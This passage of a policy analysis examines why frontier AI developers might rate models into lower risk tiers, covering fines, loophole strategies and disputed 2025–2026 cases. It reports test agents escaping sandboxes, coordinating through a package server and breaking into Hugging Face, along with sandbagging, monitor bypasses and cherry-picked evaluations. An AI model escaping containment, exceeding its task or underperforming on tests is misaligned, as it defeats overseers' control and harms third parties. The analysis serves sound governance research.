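Suppose a company with a turnover of $50 billion a year is about to release a model that would bring in $10 billion a year in revenue. The stricter tier would delay the release by two weeks. If the company loses all the revenue from those weeks, C is $10 billion × 2/52, or about $385 million.

A fine of $1 million, the maximum in California, cannot deter this company even if detection is certain, because the company earns that much from the model in 53 minutes. A fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's maximum for a wrong classification, would be $1.5 billion. With R set to zero, that fine would deter the company once *p* × *q* exceeds 385/1,500, or about 26%. If an authority checked half of all claims to the lower tier and overturned half of the wrong ones it checked, *p* × *q* would be 25%, just below that threshold.

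The maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover equals about 11 days of revenue, so it deters in this example only because the delayed model brings in a fifth of the company's revenue. If the model brought in all of it, a two-week delay would cost more than the maximum fine, which would not deter the company even if detection were certain. Fast growth also weakens the fine, because the AI Act calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover. If the turnover in the example had tripled to $50 billion in a year, the maximum fine would be $500 million, and *p* × *q* would have to exceed 77% for the fine to deter.

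However, a delay does not destroy all the revenue it postpones. Some customers wait for the new model, others keep paying for the old one, and the company saves the computing cost of the sales it misses. The result depends heavily on how much of the $385 million is lost for good:

| Share lost for good | C | *p* × *q* at which a $1.5 billion fine deters |
|---|---|---|
| All | $385 million | 26% |
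| Half | $192 million | 13% |
| A quarter | $96 million | 6.4% |
| A tenth | $38 million | 2.6% |

If the company loses only a tenth of the delayed revenue, an authority could deter it with fairly infrequent checks. The $1 million fine would still not deter it unless it lost less than 0.3% of that revenue. But the loss could also exceed the two weeks of delayed revenue. If the company permanently loses a quarter of that revenue, and a rival also wins customers worth 5% of the model's yearly revenue and keeps them for a year, C rises from $96 million to $596 million. The larger fine then deters the company only if the chance of being caught is above 40%.

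The largest developers are now bigger than the company in the example. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. Size alone doesn't change the percentages in the table, because the cost of a delay and a fine based on turnover grow together. A fixed fine, however, deters a developer less as it grows. These calculations also assume the maximum fine, and an authority may well impose less.

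### What the lower tier saves

The available estimates of compliance costs are for the EU's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that bringing a system or model into compliance costs up to €400,000, and that compliance adds up to 17% to development costs. Both figures are upper bounds that other researchers calculated, and neither measures what companies have spent.

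Even the upper bound of the saving, €400,000, is small beside the maximum fine for a large company. A fine of €15 million outweighs it once *p* × *q* passes 2.7%. A small company is harder to deter because the Act limits its fine to the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. With a turnover of €5 million, it risks a fine of at most €150,000, which is less than it saves. If the authority also makes it comply, R includes the €400,000 it had avoided, and the threshold for *p* × *q* is 73%. So the fines could deter large providers even with few inspections, but have little effect on the many small ones.

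For a frontier developer, the main burdens of a stricter tier are engineering, security, delays and lost sales, while paperwork is minor. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third of its AI Safety Levels, which required filters to stop people from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) describes the work involved. Engineers had to build the filters into the company's products and keep their running costs low. Other staff handled complaints about harmless requests that the filters had blocked, ruled on customers' requests for exemptions, and made sure that partners selling the models on other platforms ran the same filters. The work required contributions from teams with different managers and priorities.

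Besides the costly monitoring, OpenAI's safeguards for Astra included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The stricter tier also made the product less convenient. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. A ChatGPT user might be able to review the action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task would stop. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

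Customers object to such restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic issued new versions of its Fable and Mythos models after customers complained about cost, data sharing and refusals of legitimate requests. Anthropic said that its safeguards would now intervene 85% less often in medical and biological questions, and about 60% less often per session in cybersecurity work for some users. It also introduced a way to monitor business customers without storing their data, which it had originally required. None of these changes involved a lower tier. A company can reduce a tier's drawbacks by making its safeguards more precise, though outsiders may find it hard to tell more precise safeguards from weaker ones.

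Nobody has separated the sales lost to safeguards from those lost for other reasons. Mowshowitz lists data retention among the causes of Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, but he also mentions unpopular models and the strength of Astra. His account suggests that customers move quickly when a rival's model is better, so a developer that delays a release could lose more than the sales from those weeks. Karnofsky thought some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity.

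### What pushes a developer towards the higher tier

Safeguards also protect the developer from the cost of an accident. If a lower tier raises the chance of an accident that would cost the company $10 billion, each extra percentage point adds $100 million to the expected loss. In the worked example, an increase of 3.85 percentage points would cancel the $385 million saving, even without inspections or fines.

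Insurance can't remove this risk for the largest accidents. Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock market listing that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But a company can't lose more than it owns, so an accident that did $2 trillion of damage would bankrupt most developers and leave the victims with much of the bill. Liability is therefore the weakest deterrent against the most harmful accidents. A developer's decision also depends on how likely it thinks an accident is, and the people who doubt that a model is dangerous are the same people who would rate it in the lower tier.

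A stock market listing adds a legal risk. The State of AI, a news site, points out that a company can be liable to investors for the risk factors in its prospectus, which are formal statements about what could go wrong. A developer that tells shareholders its models may be dangerous, then rates them as safe on weak evidence, could face shareholder claims after an accident as well as a regulator's fine.

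Concern for reputation can push a developer towards either a higher or a lower tier. A company that releases a dangerous model may lose customers everywhere, but one that restricts its models may lose some too. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow its models to be used for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that the company warns in its prospectus of significant reputational harm from the dispute, and says customers might delay or abandon purchases. The dispute was about permitted uses rather than a risk tier, but it shows that caution can antagonise a large buyer.

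Staff are a steadier influence. Developers compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom choose an employer for its record on safety. The State of AI reports that one of them, Coxon, joined Anthropic in 2026 for that reason. He described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving ahead. Employees also know how much effort went into the tests. If one of them tells an authority that the testers gave a model poor tools, the authority is more likely to run a check, and the check is more likely to succeed. Laws that protect whistleblowers therefore strengthen deterrence without changing the fine.

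There is less evidence that customers want caution. A bank or a hospital might well pay for a supplier with strong protections, but the complaints that led Anthropic to adjust its safeguards came from customers who wanted fewer interruptions. Governments may matter more than customers. When OpenAI delayed Astra, it voluntarily told the Trump administration of its plans, a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A high rating can also serve as advertising, since investors and customers can take it as a sign that the model is unusually capable.

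OpenAI rated Astra Critical while preparing to list on the stock market, so the reasons to choose the higher tier can evidently sometimes outweigh the disadvantages. But OpenAI made the decision within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, when outsiders were watching closely and an error would have been especially embarrassing. R was probably much higher than usual, so the decision is weak evidence of what the company would do at a quieter time.

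### Ways to reach the lower tier

A developer can often reach a lower tier without making a false statement. Yew and colleagues call such conduct "avoision", an existing legal term for behaviour on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. They include only strategies that obey the letter of the AI Act, defeat its purpose and save the company money. They sort these strategies by the part of the law the company exploits.

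The first group concerns the Act's scope. A company might argue that its product is not an AI system at all because a human reviews the output or conventional software turns it into the final result. Neither step necessarily makes the product safer. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the reviewer may approve most of the machine's mistakes. A company might also run its models outside the EU and send users inside the EU only a person's decision or the output of conventional software.

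The second group exploits exemptions. The Act exempts systems that developers build solely for scientific research, and a company could label commercial work as research, then use the results in products. The Act also has an exemption for open-source systems, but it excludes high-risk ones, and the relief for open-source models excludes those with systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights can therefore spare a company some lighter duties, but not those of the strictest tiers.

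The third group concerns the choice between categories, and is the form of avoision closest to under-classification. A company might market a product for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in education, because education is one of the Act's high-risk areas and general-purpose models have fewer duties. It might also keep a powerful model below the threshold for systemic risk, or shift the role of provider, which carries the heaviest duties, onto another company.

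These cases are mostly hypotheses. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of companies using such strategies against the Act, which was still new when they wrote in 2025. They argue largely by analogy. Japan killed hundreds of whales a year under a research exemption, and Volkswagen installed devices that cut its cars' emissions during tests. These examples show that governments and companies exploit exemptions and tests, but not how often AI developers will. They also concede that courts may reject some of the strategies. If a court interprets a category by its purpose, a product that seemed to have avoided the stricter tier lawfully turns out to be under-classified.

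The methods open to a frontier developer overlap with this list, but some apply to the developer's own framework instead of the law. One is to choose favourable tests. For example, a developer could run ten suitable benchmarks and base its rating on the three where the model did worst. Yew and colleagues compare this to "fairwashing", in which a company searches for a fairness measure that makes its system look fair. An auditor who receives only the chosen results will find nothing false in them, so *q* is low. The auditor needs a complete list of the tests the developer ran, or a list the developer fixed in advance.

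Weak elicitation makes the score on even a well-chosen test misleading, though the developer reports it accurately. Sandbagging is a more deliberate version, in which a developer sets up a model to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite research showing that training can make a model's test performance depend on a password. Sandbagging would leave traces in the training data and would be hard to explain innocently. A small testing budget leaves only a record of low spending, which the developer can blame on a deadline. Weak elicitation therefore seems more likely than sandbagging and harder to prove.

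Where the tier depends on intended use, a provider can lower it by describing one modest task, even if it knows that customers will find others. Under the AI Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose can become the provider, so a narrow description can also shift the provider's duties to the customer. Frontier developers can similarly argue that a threshold written for general models does not apply to a specialised one, as xAI did for a coding model, according to Gallagher.

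A developer can also reach a lower tier by splitting a system into parts that each really do pose only a modest risk. For example, a company might use one tool to extract facts from a job application, a second to score them and a third to sort the scores, and assess each tool alone. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that developers will break up, modularise or rebrand high-risk systems to stay below regulatory thresholds without reducing the harm much. He reasons from how organisations adapt to rules and does not measure how often this happens. The European Commission's draft guidelines would disallow such splitting for high-risk uses, but an inspector would first have to discover that the parts belong together.

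Developers could also use a form of splitting to avoid thresholds based on computing power. Yew and colleagues suggest that a developer could spread training over many separate devices, some of them beyond its control. The total computing power would be hard to calculate, which would give the developer an excuse for not knowing that it had crossed the threshold. This is less plausible for the largest models, because developers train them mainly in data centres that they own or rent, and they track their use of those centres closely.

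Calling a new model an update lets a developer rely on old test results. Most frameworks and laws require a fresh assessment only after a significant change, and the developer decides what is significant. The AI Act has the same weakness for companies that adapt someone else's high-risk system, because they take on a provider's duties if they modify it substantially. Yew and colleagues expect some of these companies to change a model's behaviour through written instructions instead of further training, even when the effect is the same, because instructions look less like a modification. A rule based on how much the model's performance has changed, rather than how the company changed it, would close this gap, but applying it would require testing the model.

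Finally, a developer can interpret a threshold generously or rewrite it. Anyone who applies vague criteria can interpret them generously, but an auditor can compare that reading with the text. Only a company that controls the text can rewrite it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one. Its earlier policy had ruled out releasing any model above medium risk. Such a change can save as much money as a lower rating, and *q* falls to zero because the company has broken no rule.

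### The pressure inside Anthropic

Under Anthropic's earlier safety policy, C was very large and there was no fine. Karnofsky, who had worked on the policy full time since January 2025 and led its rewrite, published his account on 24 February 2026, the day the new version appeared. The views in it were his own, not the company's.

Karnofsky was concerned about the next two thresholds, one for AI that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the other for AI that could do AI research. The policy gave few details about the safeguards for this level, but people generally understood it to require security good enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve such security in that time unless the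 company paused development, possibly for years, or accepted nearly equivalent restrictions.

Declaring that a model had crossed either line could therefore have been "extremely damaging to the company", and he expected little public benefit because competitors would have carried on. As a result, he felt pressure to declare dangerous abilities absent. There was similar pressure to conclude that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough, which would have let the company avoid the damage even after it accepted the higher tier. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he wished the company were not in that position.

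Karnofsky's report of this pressure deserves more weight than his view that the decisions were nevertheless reasonable. He saw the decisions from close up, and an employee has little obvious reason to invent a pressure that casts doubt on the employer's own ratings. However, he used that pressure to argue for the new policy, which he favoured. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists the same incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the change. Because Karnofsky helped the company apply the policy, an outsider with access to the test records would need to confirm that the decisions were reasonable.

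One earlier decision supports him. Anthropic activated the third safety level in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic had therefore accepted a stricter tier while unsure how high the risk was. But the safeguards for that level were achievable and the company could keep selling its models, so the decision doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if the stricter tier had meant a pause.

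Karnofsky calls the gap between these two kinds of proof a "grey zone". Under-classification would be hardest to punish there, because if nobody can show that the risk is either low or high, an auditor will rarely be able to prove that the lower tier was wrong. A rule that presumed the higher tier in such cases would raise *q*, because the company would have to show that the risk was low. It would also raise the number of harmless models for which companies had to bear the full cost.

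Anthropic's new policy instead reduced C by dropping the implied promise to pause. It also required regular reports on the risk from all the company's models, including those for internal use only. Karnofsky argued that staff would find it easier to write honestly about risk when a frank conclusion no longer triggered excessive, self-imposed consequences. The inequality supports this reasoning, but a higher rating now also requires less of the company. Gallagher regards the same revision as evidence that companies drop commitments when they become inconvenient.

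Karnofsky thought that the best safety targets are ambitious but achievable, and Anthropic's old policy jumped from a level that the company could meet to one that it could meet only by stopping. A possible middle course is a framework with more tiers, each adding safeguards that a company could build within months. This would make it easier for a developer to admit that a model had reached the next tier, while still imposing real duties. It would not help if nobody can yet build the safeguards that a dangerous model needs.

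## Contested classifications of frontier models, 2025 to 2026

In several public cases, nobody can show that a model's risk is either low or high. Anthropic and OpenAI have put models in a stricter tier before they had proof that the models belonged there. Outsiders have also accused OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic of ignoring a threshold, reading it narrowly or rewriting it. No regulator has publicly upheld or overturned any of these decisions, so the best available check is to compare what each company did with its written policy.

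### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The company could not show whether the model was above or below the threshold for help with biological and chemical weapons.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic for narrowing the level's security standard about a week before moving its model up to that level. The change made the standard easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders, such as employees who already had some access to the systems that process the weights.

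### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI faced a similar doubt about its High threshold for hacking in February 2026. In November 2025 it had placed the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below that threshold, but expected its models to cross it soon. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model in the series, describes three tests and sets a minimum score for each. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three minimum scores.

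| Test | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | Solve professional-level hacking puzzles | About equal | About equal |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in web applications | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Complete multi-step attacks on a simulated network | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |

OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex missed the High tier because it was not consistent enough, a quality OpenAI linked to CVE-Bench. OpenAI ran 34 challenges from that test three times each, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. If CVE-Bench decided the classification, that gap was the difference between the two tiers.

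Outside tests gave less reason for a High rating. Irregular, a security company, found that GPT-5.3-Codex solved 86% of its network-attack challenges, 72% of its vulnerability challenges and 53% of those on evading detection. An earlier general-purpose model, GPT-5.2, had scored 100%, 80% and 53% with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI considered good results on its own three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because simulated networks lack the defences and clutter of real ones.

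OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule out that the model belonged in that tier. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less guarded, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that this was the company's first model that "hits" the tier.

Because of the rating, OpenAI added protections against misuse, including a two-stage monitor for conversations and identity checks for people who often used the model for risky security work. Testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the monitor found six methods that defeated it on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute needed about ten hours to build its own method, which often worked after repeated tries. OpenAI considered the remaining risk acceptable, partly because it expected to detect and ban people who got past the protections.

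The dispute was about whether the model needed protections against misalignment, which means acting against its developer's intentions. The *Preparedness Framework* also requires these protections for a model rated High for hacking if OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released the model without them and so had broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's answer that the protections were necessary only if a model combined High hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI had already given this interpretation in a note in the system card, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify it.

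OpenAI relied on the words "in conjunction with", which appear in the column of its framework's table that describes the risk. The next column lists the safeguards, and its requirement for large-scale internal use has no such condition. The framework also lets OpenAI cite a model's lack of autonomous ability in a safeguards report, which is OpenAI's written case that it has reduced the model's risks enough. This suggests that OpenAI could have argued that GPT-5.3-Codex was not autonomous enough to be dangerous, but had to do so in such a report. OpenAI conceded in the system card that its monitoring of internal use, which did not work in real time, would not have been adequate for a safeguards report.

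The framework gives some support to OpenAI's interpretation. Staff choose safeguards by first identifying plausible ways for harm to occur, and the table describes misalignment as a danger only when a model is also autonomous. But few people who publicly examined the text agreed with the company. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, reached the same conclusion.

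The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already led rankings for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy, but said that substitute tests had shown no long-range autonomy and that its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had concluded the same. It said it was confident it had complied with the law. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

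OpenAI could not rule out that the model had High hacking ability, so it assumed that it did. It also could not measure long-range autonomy well, but in that case it assumed that the model lacked the ability. OpenAI had spent months building the safeguards that High hacking ability required, and was still developing the ones it would have needed for autonomy. Since OpenAI chose the higher tier, this was not under-classification. But a company can avoid much of the work a tier involves by interpreting its requirements narrowly.

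### The models behind the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI measured how well its models could hack, with most of their usual safeguards off so that the results would show their full ability. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before. The models worked as agents inside sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. OpenAI described what happened next in a technical report on 26 August.

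Agents stuck on their tasks began leaving notes for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. They used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online and combined them with flaws in the company's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one, and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

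The warnings had begun on 26 June, when agents exploited a previously unknown flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the server as a message board, but they decided the run did not have to stop.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release and for which it had announced no tier. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Several outside experts thought the episode met the definition of Critical. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, quotes Calvin, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. Wildeford said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

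Johnston also saw a possible defence. A model can qualify as Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened systems. If that phrase means a model must produce exploits at every level, including the worst, the break-in might not count. Johnston's example was a flaw in the core of an operating system, or kernel, which would give an attacker deep control of the computer. If the phrase means only that flaws of any severity count, the case for Critical is stronger.

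The technical report, published a month after Johnston spoke, supports OpenAI's case on this point. On 19 July, agents broke through the kernel of one of OpenAI's own machines by adapting a published exploit for a known flaw. OpenAI describes no previously unknown kernel flaw, so under the strict interpretation the agents did not meet this part of the definition.

However, the other route to Critical, a novel attack on hardened targets given only a general goal, has no stated severity condition. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI also wrote in the technical report that agents working together can "successfully attack hardened production environments", close to the threshold's wording. OpenAI could respond that the agents needed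 leaked credentials and pooled the work of many separate runs, whereas the threshold describes what a single model can do.

OpenAI did not make that argument in the technical report. When Nolan asked whether the models were Critical, a spokesperson did not answer but promised the report would follow. The report gave neither model a tier and mentioned the *Preparedness Framework* only to explain the Safety Advisory Group's role.

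OpenAI still took some of the steps that a Critical rating would have required. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and moved the weights to restricted storage. But the Critical tier is meant to ensure that safeguards are in place during development. If OpenAI had rated the model Critical in late June, its framework would have required it to halt development before the break-in. However, one compromised server would have been weak evidence that the model could attack many systems. The sequence also shows a weakness in any system that bases tiers on test results, because the model was most dangerous during the tests, when OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards to measure its capabilities.

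Johnston also returned to the February dispute, in which OpenAI had argued that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need protections against misalignment because it lacked long-range autonomy. The agents in July had worked for days without direction, so OpenAI could not use that argument to justify the absence of those protections for the research model.

### Astra

OpenAI has said that Astra took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. But on 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model from the same family, with different later training, took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster. They used secrets that earlier agents had left behind, so the takeover was weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier for Astra.

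OpenAI published more of its evidence on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped the hardened browser and also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

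OpenAI concluded from this that Astra was Critical. If it relied on the part of the definition about unknown flaws, it interpreted "many" hardened systems loosely, since its examples were one browser and one operating system. The research model had attacked at least as many kinds of system in July, though a modern browser is probably a much harder target than a package server. OpenAI has not publicly explained why Astra received a Critical rating and the research model received none.

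The framework calls for a halt to development at the Critical level, but OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that many tasks and its largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold, while smaller training runs continued. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In a single announcement four days later, it declared Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. So, by OpenAI's account, Astra was never formally Critical without adequate safeguards, and the duty to halt never fully took effect.

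The timing of the formal decision therefore mattered, and press accounts differed on it. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had already decided that Astra was a Critical risk. OpenAI's own post that day said that Astra might be one, as did Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). To OpenAI's credit, it added safeguards before it was certain. The framework calls for extra protection when a company forecast puts a model in the Critical tier, and OpenAI began to provide it within a day of its first doubts.

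In April 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the top tier. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, so it was deciding what that tier required while preparing to release a model that might belong in it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks" because of the general pause after the break-in and the extra time needed to make the launch safe. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the delay was due to the model's possible Critical classification.

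### Grok Code Fast 1

Some thresholds determine whether a company should release a model at all. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a framework that required a model to score below 50% on MASK, a test of dishonesty, before release. The test compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. The score is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

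About a week later, xAI released a programming model called Grok Code Fast 1. The *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a score of 71.9%, well above the limit, but did not mention the limit. It described the model as a low risk for both misuse and loss of control. xAI said the score raised no serious concerns because the model was for programming and the company did not expect many people to use it as a general assistant.

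Elsewhere in the card, xAI acknowledged that people could use the model for general-purpose chat, and said it had therefore repeated most of the safety tests it ran on Grok 4. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater danger when a model acts as an agent. xAI tested the model's honesty in plain conversation, without a programming agent's tools, so the result is weak evidence of how honest the model is while it writes code. The score is less alarming for that reason, but it still exceeds the limit.

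xAI could have added an exception for specialised models when it revised the framework. It did not. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, keeps the limit for releasing a system, with no exception for programming models. The company presents this version as compliant with SB 53, so a similar release in 2026 could bring a penalty.

Later models scored just below the limit. Microsoft's catalogue page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* lists a dishonesty rate of 47% for that model when it reasons before answering, but 63% when it doesn't. Gallagher reports 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking. The limit worked as intended if xAI trained these models to be more honest until they passed, but it had much less effect if xAI chose the settings that gave a passing score. Two results are too few to tell which happened, and the framework does not specify whether a model must pass in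 every mode.

xAI's MASK limit was probably a poor measure of danger. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophic misalignment. But this is still the clearest case in the group, because xAI had published a number that anyone could compare with the result.

### Google's Deep Think update

Google's case was about whether an updated product needed new tests. Gallagher quotes Google's promise, in its Frontier Safety Framework, to evaluate a model again after "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, almost double the 45.1% Google had reported for the first version in November 2025. Comparing the new version with Gemini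 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%, overstates the change.

Google announced no new risk rating with the Deep Think update. A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run additional evaluations and that these supported the launch. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed seven days later with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, and that for a week people were using an unannounced frontier model while Google cited tests of its predecessor.

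Her inference is plausible but unproven. More time to think can by itself raise a model's scores on reasoning tests substantially, and ARC-AGI-2 does not measure help with weapons or hacking. But Google's promise covers any material increase in performance, and it is hard to call a near doubling of the score immaterial. If the additional evaluations were thorough, Google met the substance of its commitment, but outsiders had only the spokesperson's word to go on.

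### Anthropic's change of policy

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if, in Axios's summary, its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. No particular model was in dispute. Gallagher notes that two researchers, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. She also quotes a TIME interview in which Kaplan explained that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

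Gallagher also objects to how Anthropic complied with California's SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy it. She says this framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and that the detailed commitments stayed in the voluntary policy. If she is right, Anthropic could drop its promise to pause without violating the framework, which is the document California can enforce.

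Counting wrong classifications would not reveal a change like this. Anthropic could place every model in the correct tier before and after the revision, yet be required to do less for the top tiers afterward. To detect such changes, an outsider would have to compare what each tier required in successive versions of the policy.

### California's complaint

Most of these disputes began with documents that the companies had published themselves. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It also alleges that OpenAI responded to subpoenas with some public information, blog posts, and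 redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

The state also alleges that OpenAI's agents carried out similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of sensitive health information. It claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, misled the public about its safeguards, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped the test environment. The state has yet to prove these allegations, and they differ from OpenAI's account on at least one point. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the technical report, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and that it contacted Hugging Face after finding that company's credentials in its investigation.

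The heading of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state can therefore argue that OpenAI endangered and misled the public without first proving that the company put a model in the wrong tier. A loss of control does not by itself mean that a model was misclassified, because an agent can escape a badly configured sandbox without much skill. But 80 incidents would provide considerable evidence of what OpenAI's unreleased models can do, and an auditor would want to see it before accepting a rating. A watchdog that relies on published documents has little chance of getting the details if a state with subpoena powers could not.

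### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

In the three precautionary cases, companies chose the higher tier while they were unsure. In the disputed cases, critics accused companies of doing too little. These cases do not show which way developers lean overall, because each kind becomes public for different reasons. Companies have good reason to publicize their caution, and they have to explain the new restrictions to customers anyway, but they have no reason to draw attention to a doubtful low rating, especially for a model they use only internally. Watchdogs look for broken promises and rarely investigate whether a company has rated a harmless model too high.

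The total depends heavily on how many cases stay hidden. Suppose three precautionary ratings and three wrong low ratings are publicly known. If the public hears of every precautionary rating but only one in ten wrong low ratings, the true totals are three and about 30. If the public hears of every wrong low rating as well, the totals are equal. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth. Nobody has counted the models that companies correctly placed in the lower tier either, and calculating an error rate would require that count.

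The cases also come disproportionately from companies that publish a lot. OpenAI appears often partly because its system cards and incident reports give critics something to check, and xAI's breach was easy to spot because it had set a numerical limit. A developer with vague thresholds and short reports would attract fewer complaints even if its ratings were worse. To measure bias towards lower tiers, an outside body would need to get a list of every rating, including those for internal models, and check a random sample against the original test records.

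Among the publicly documented disputes, only the Hugging Face case was mainly about which tier a model belonged in. The others were about whether a limit applied, whether a product needed new tests, or what a company had to do after accepting a tier. Companies were most willing to accept a stricter tier when they could provide the required safeguards and keep selling the model. None of these cases shows a developer choosing a tier that would have delayed a commercial release by months, the situation in which the incentive to under-classify would be strongest.

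## Chemicals: companies that classify their own substances and sites

Chemical companies in the European Union have classified the hazards of their own products for many years, and there are enough of these classifications to calculate error rates, which nobody can yet do for frontier models. According to EU Transition Pathways, an EU website for industry, the EU's public inventory holds about 7 million company-submitted classifications, compared with some 4,400 that the EU has made binding.

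### How EU companies classify and register

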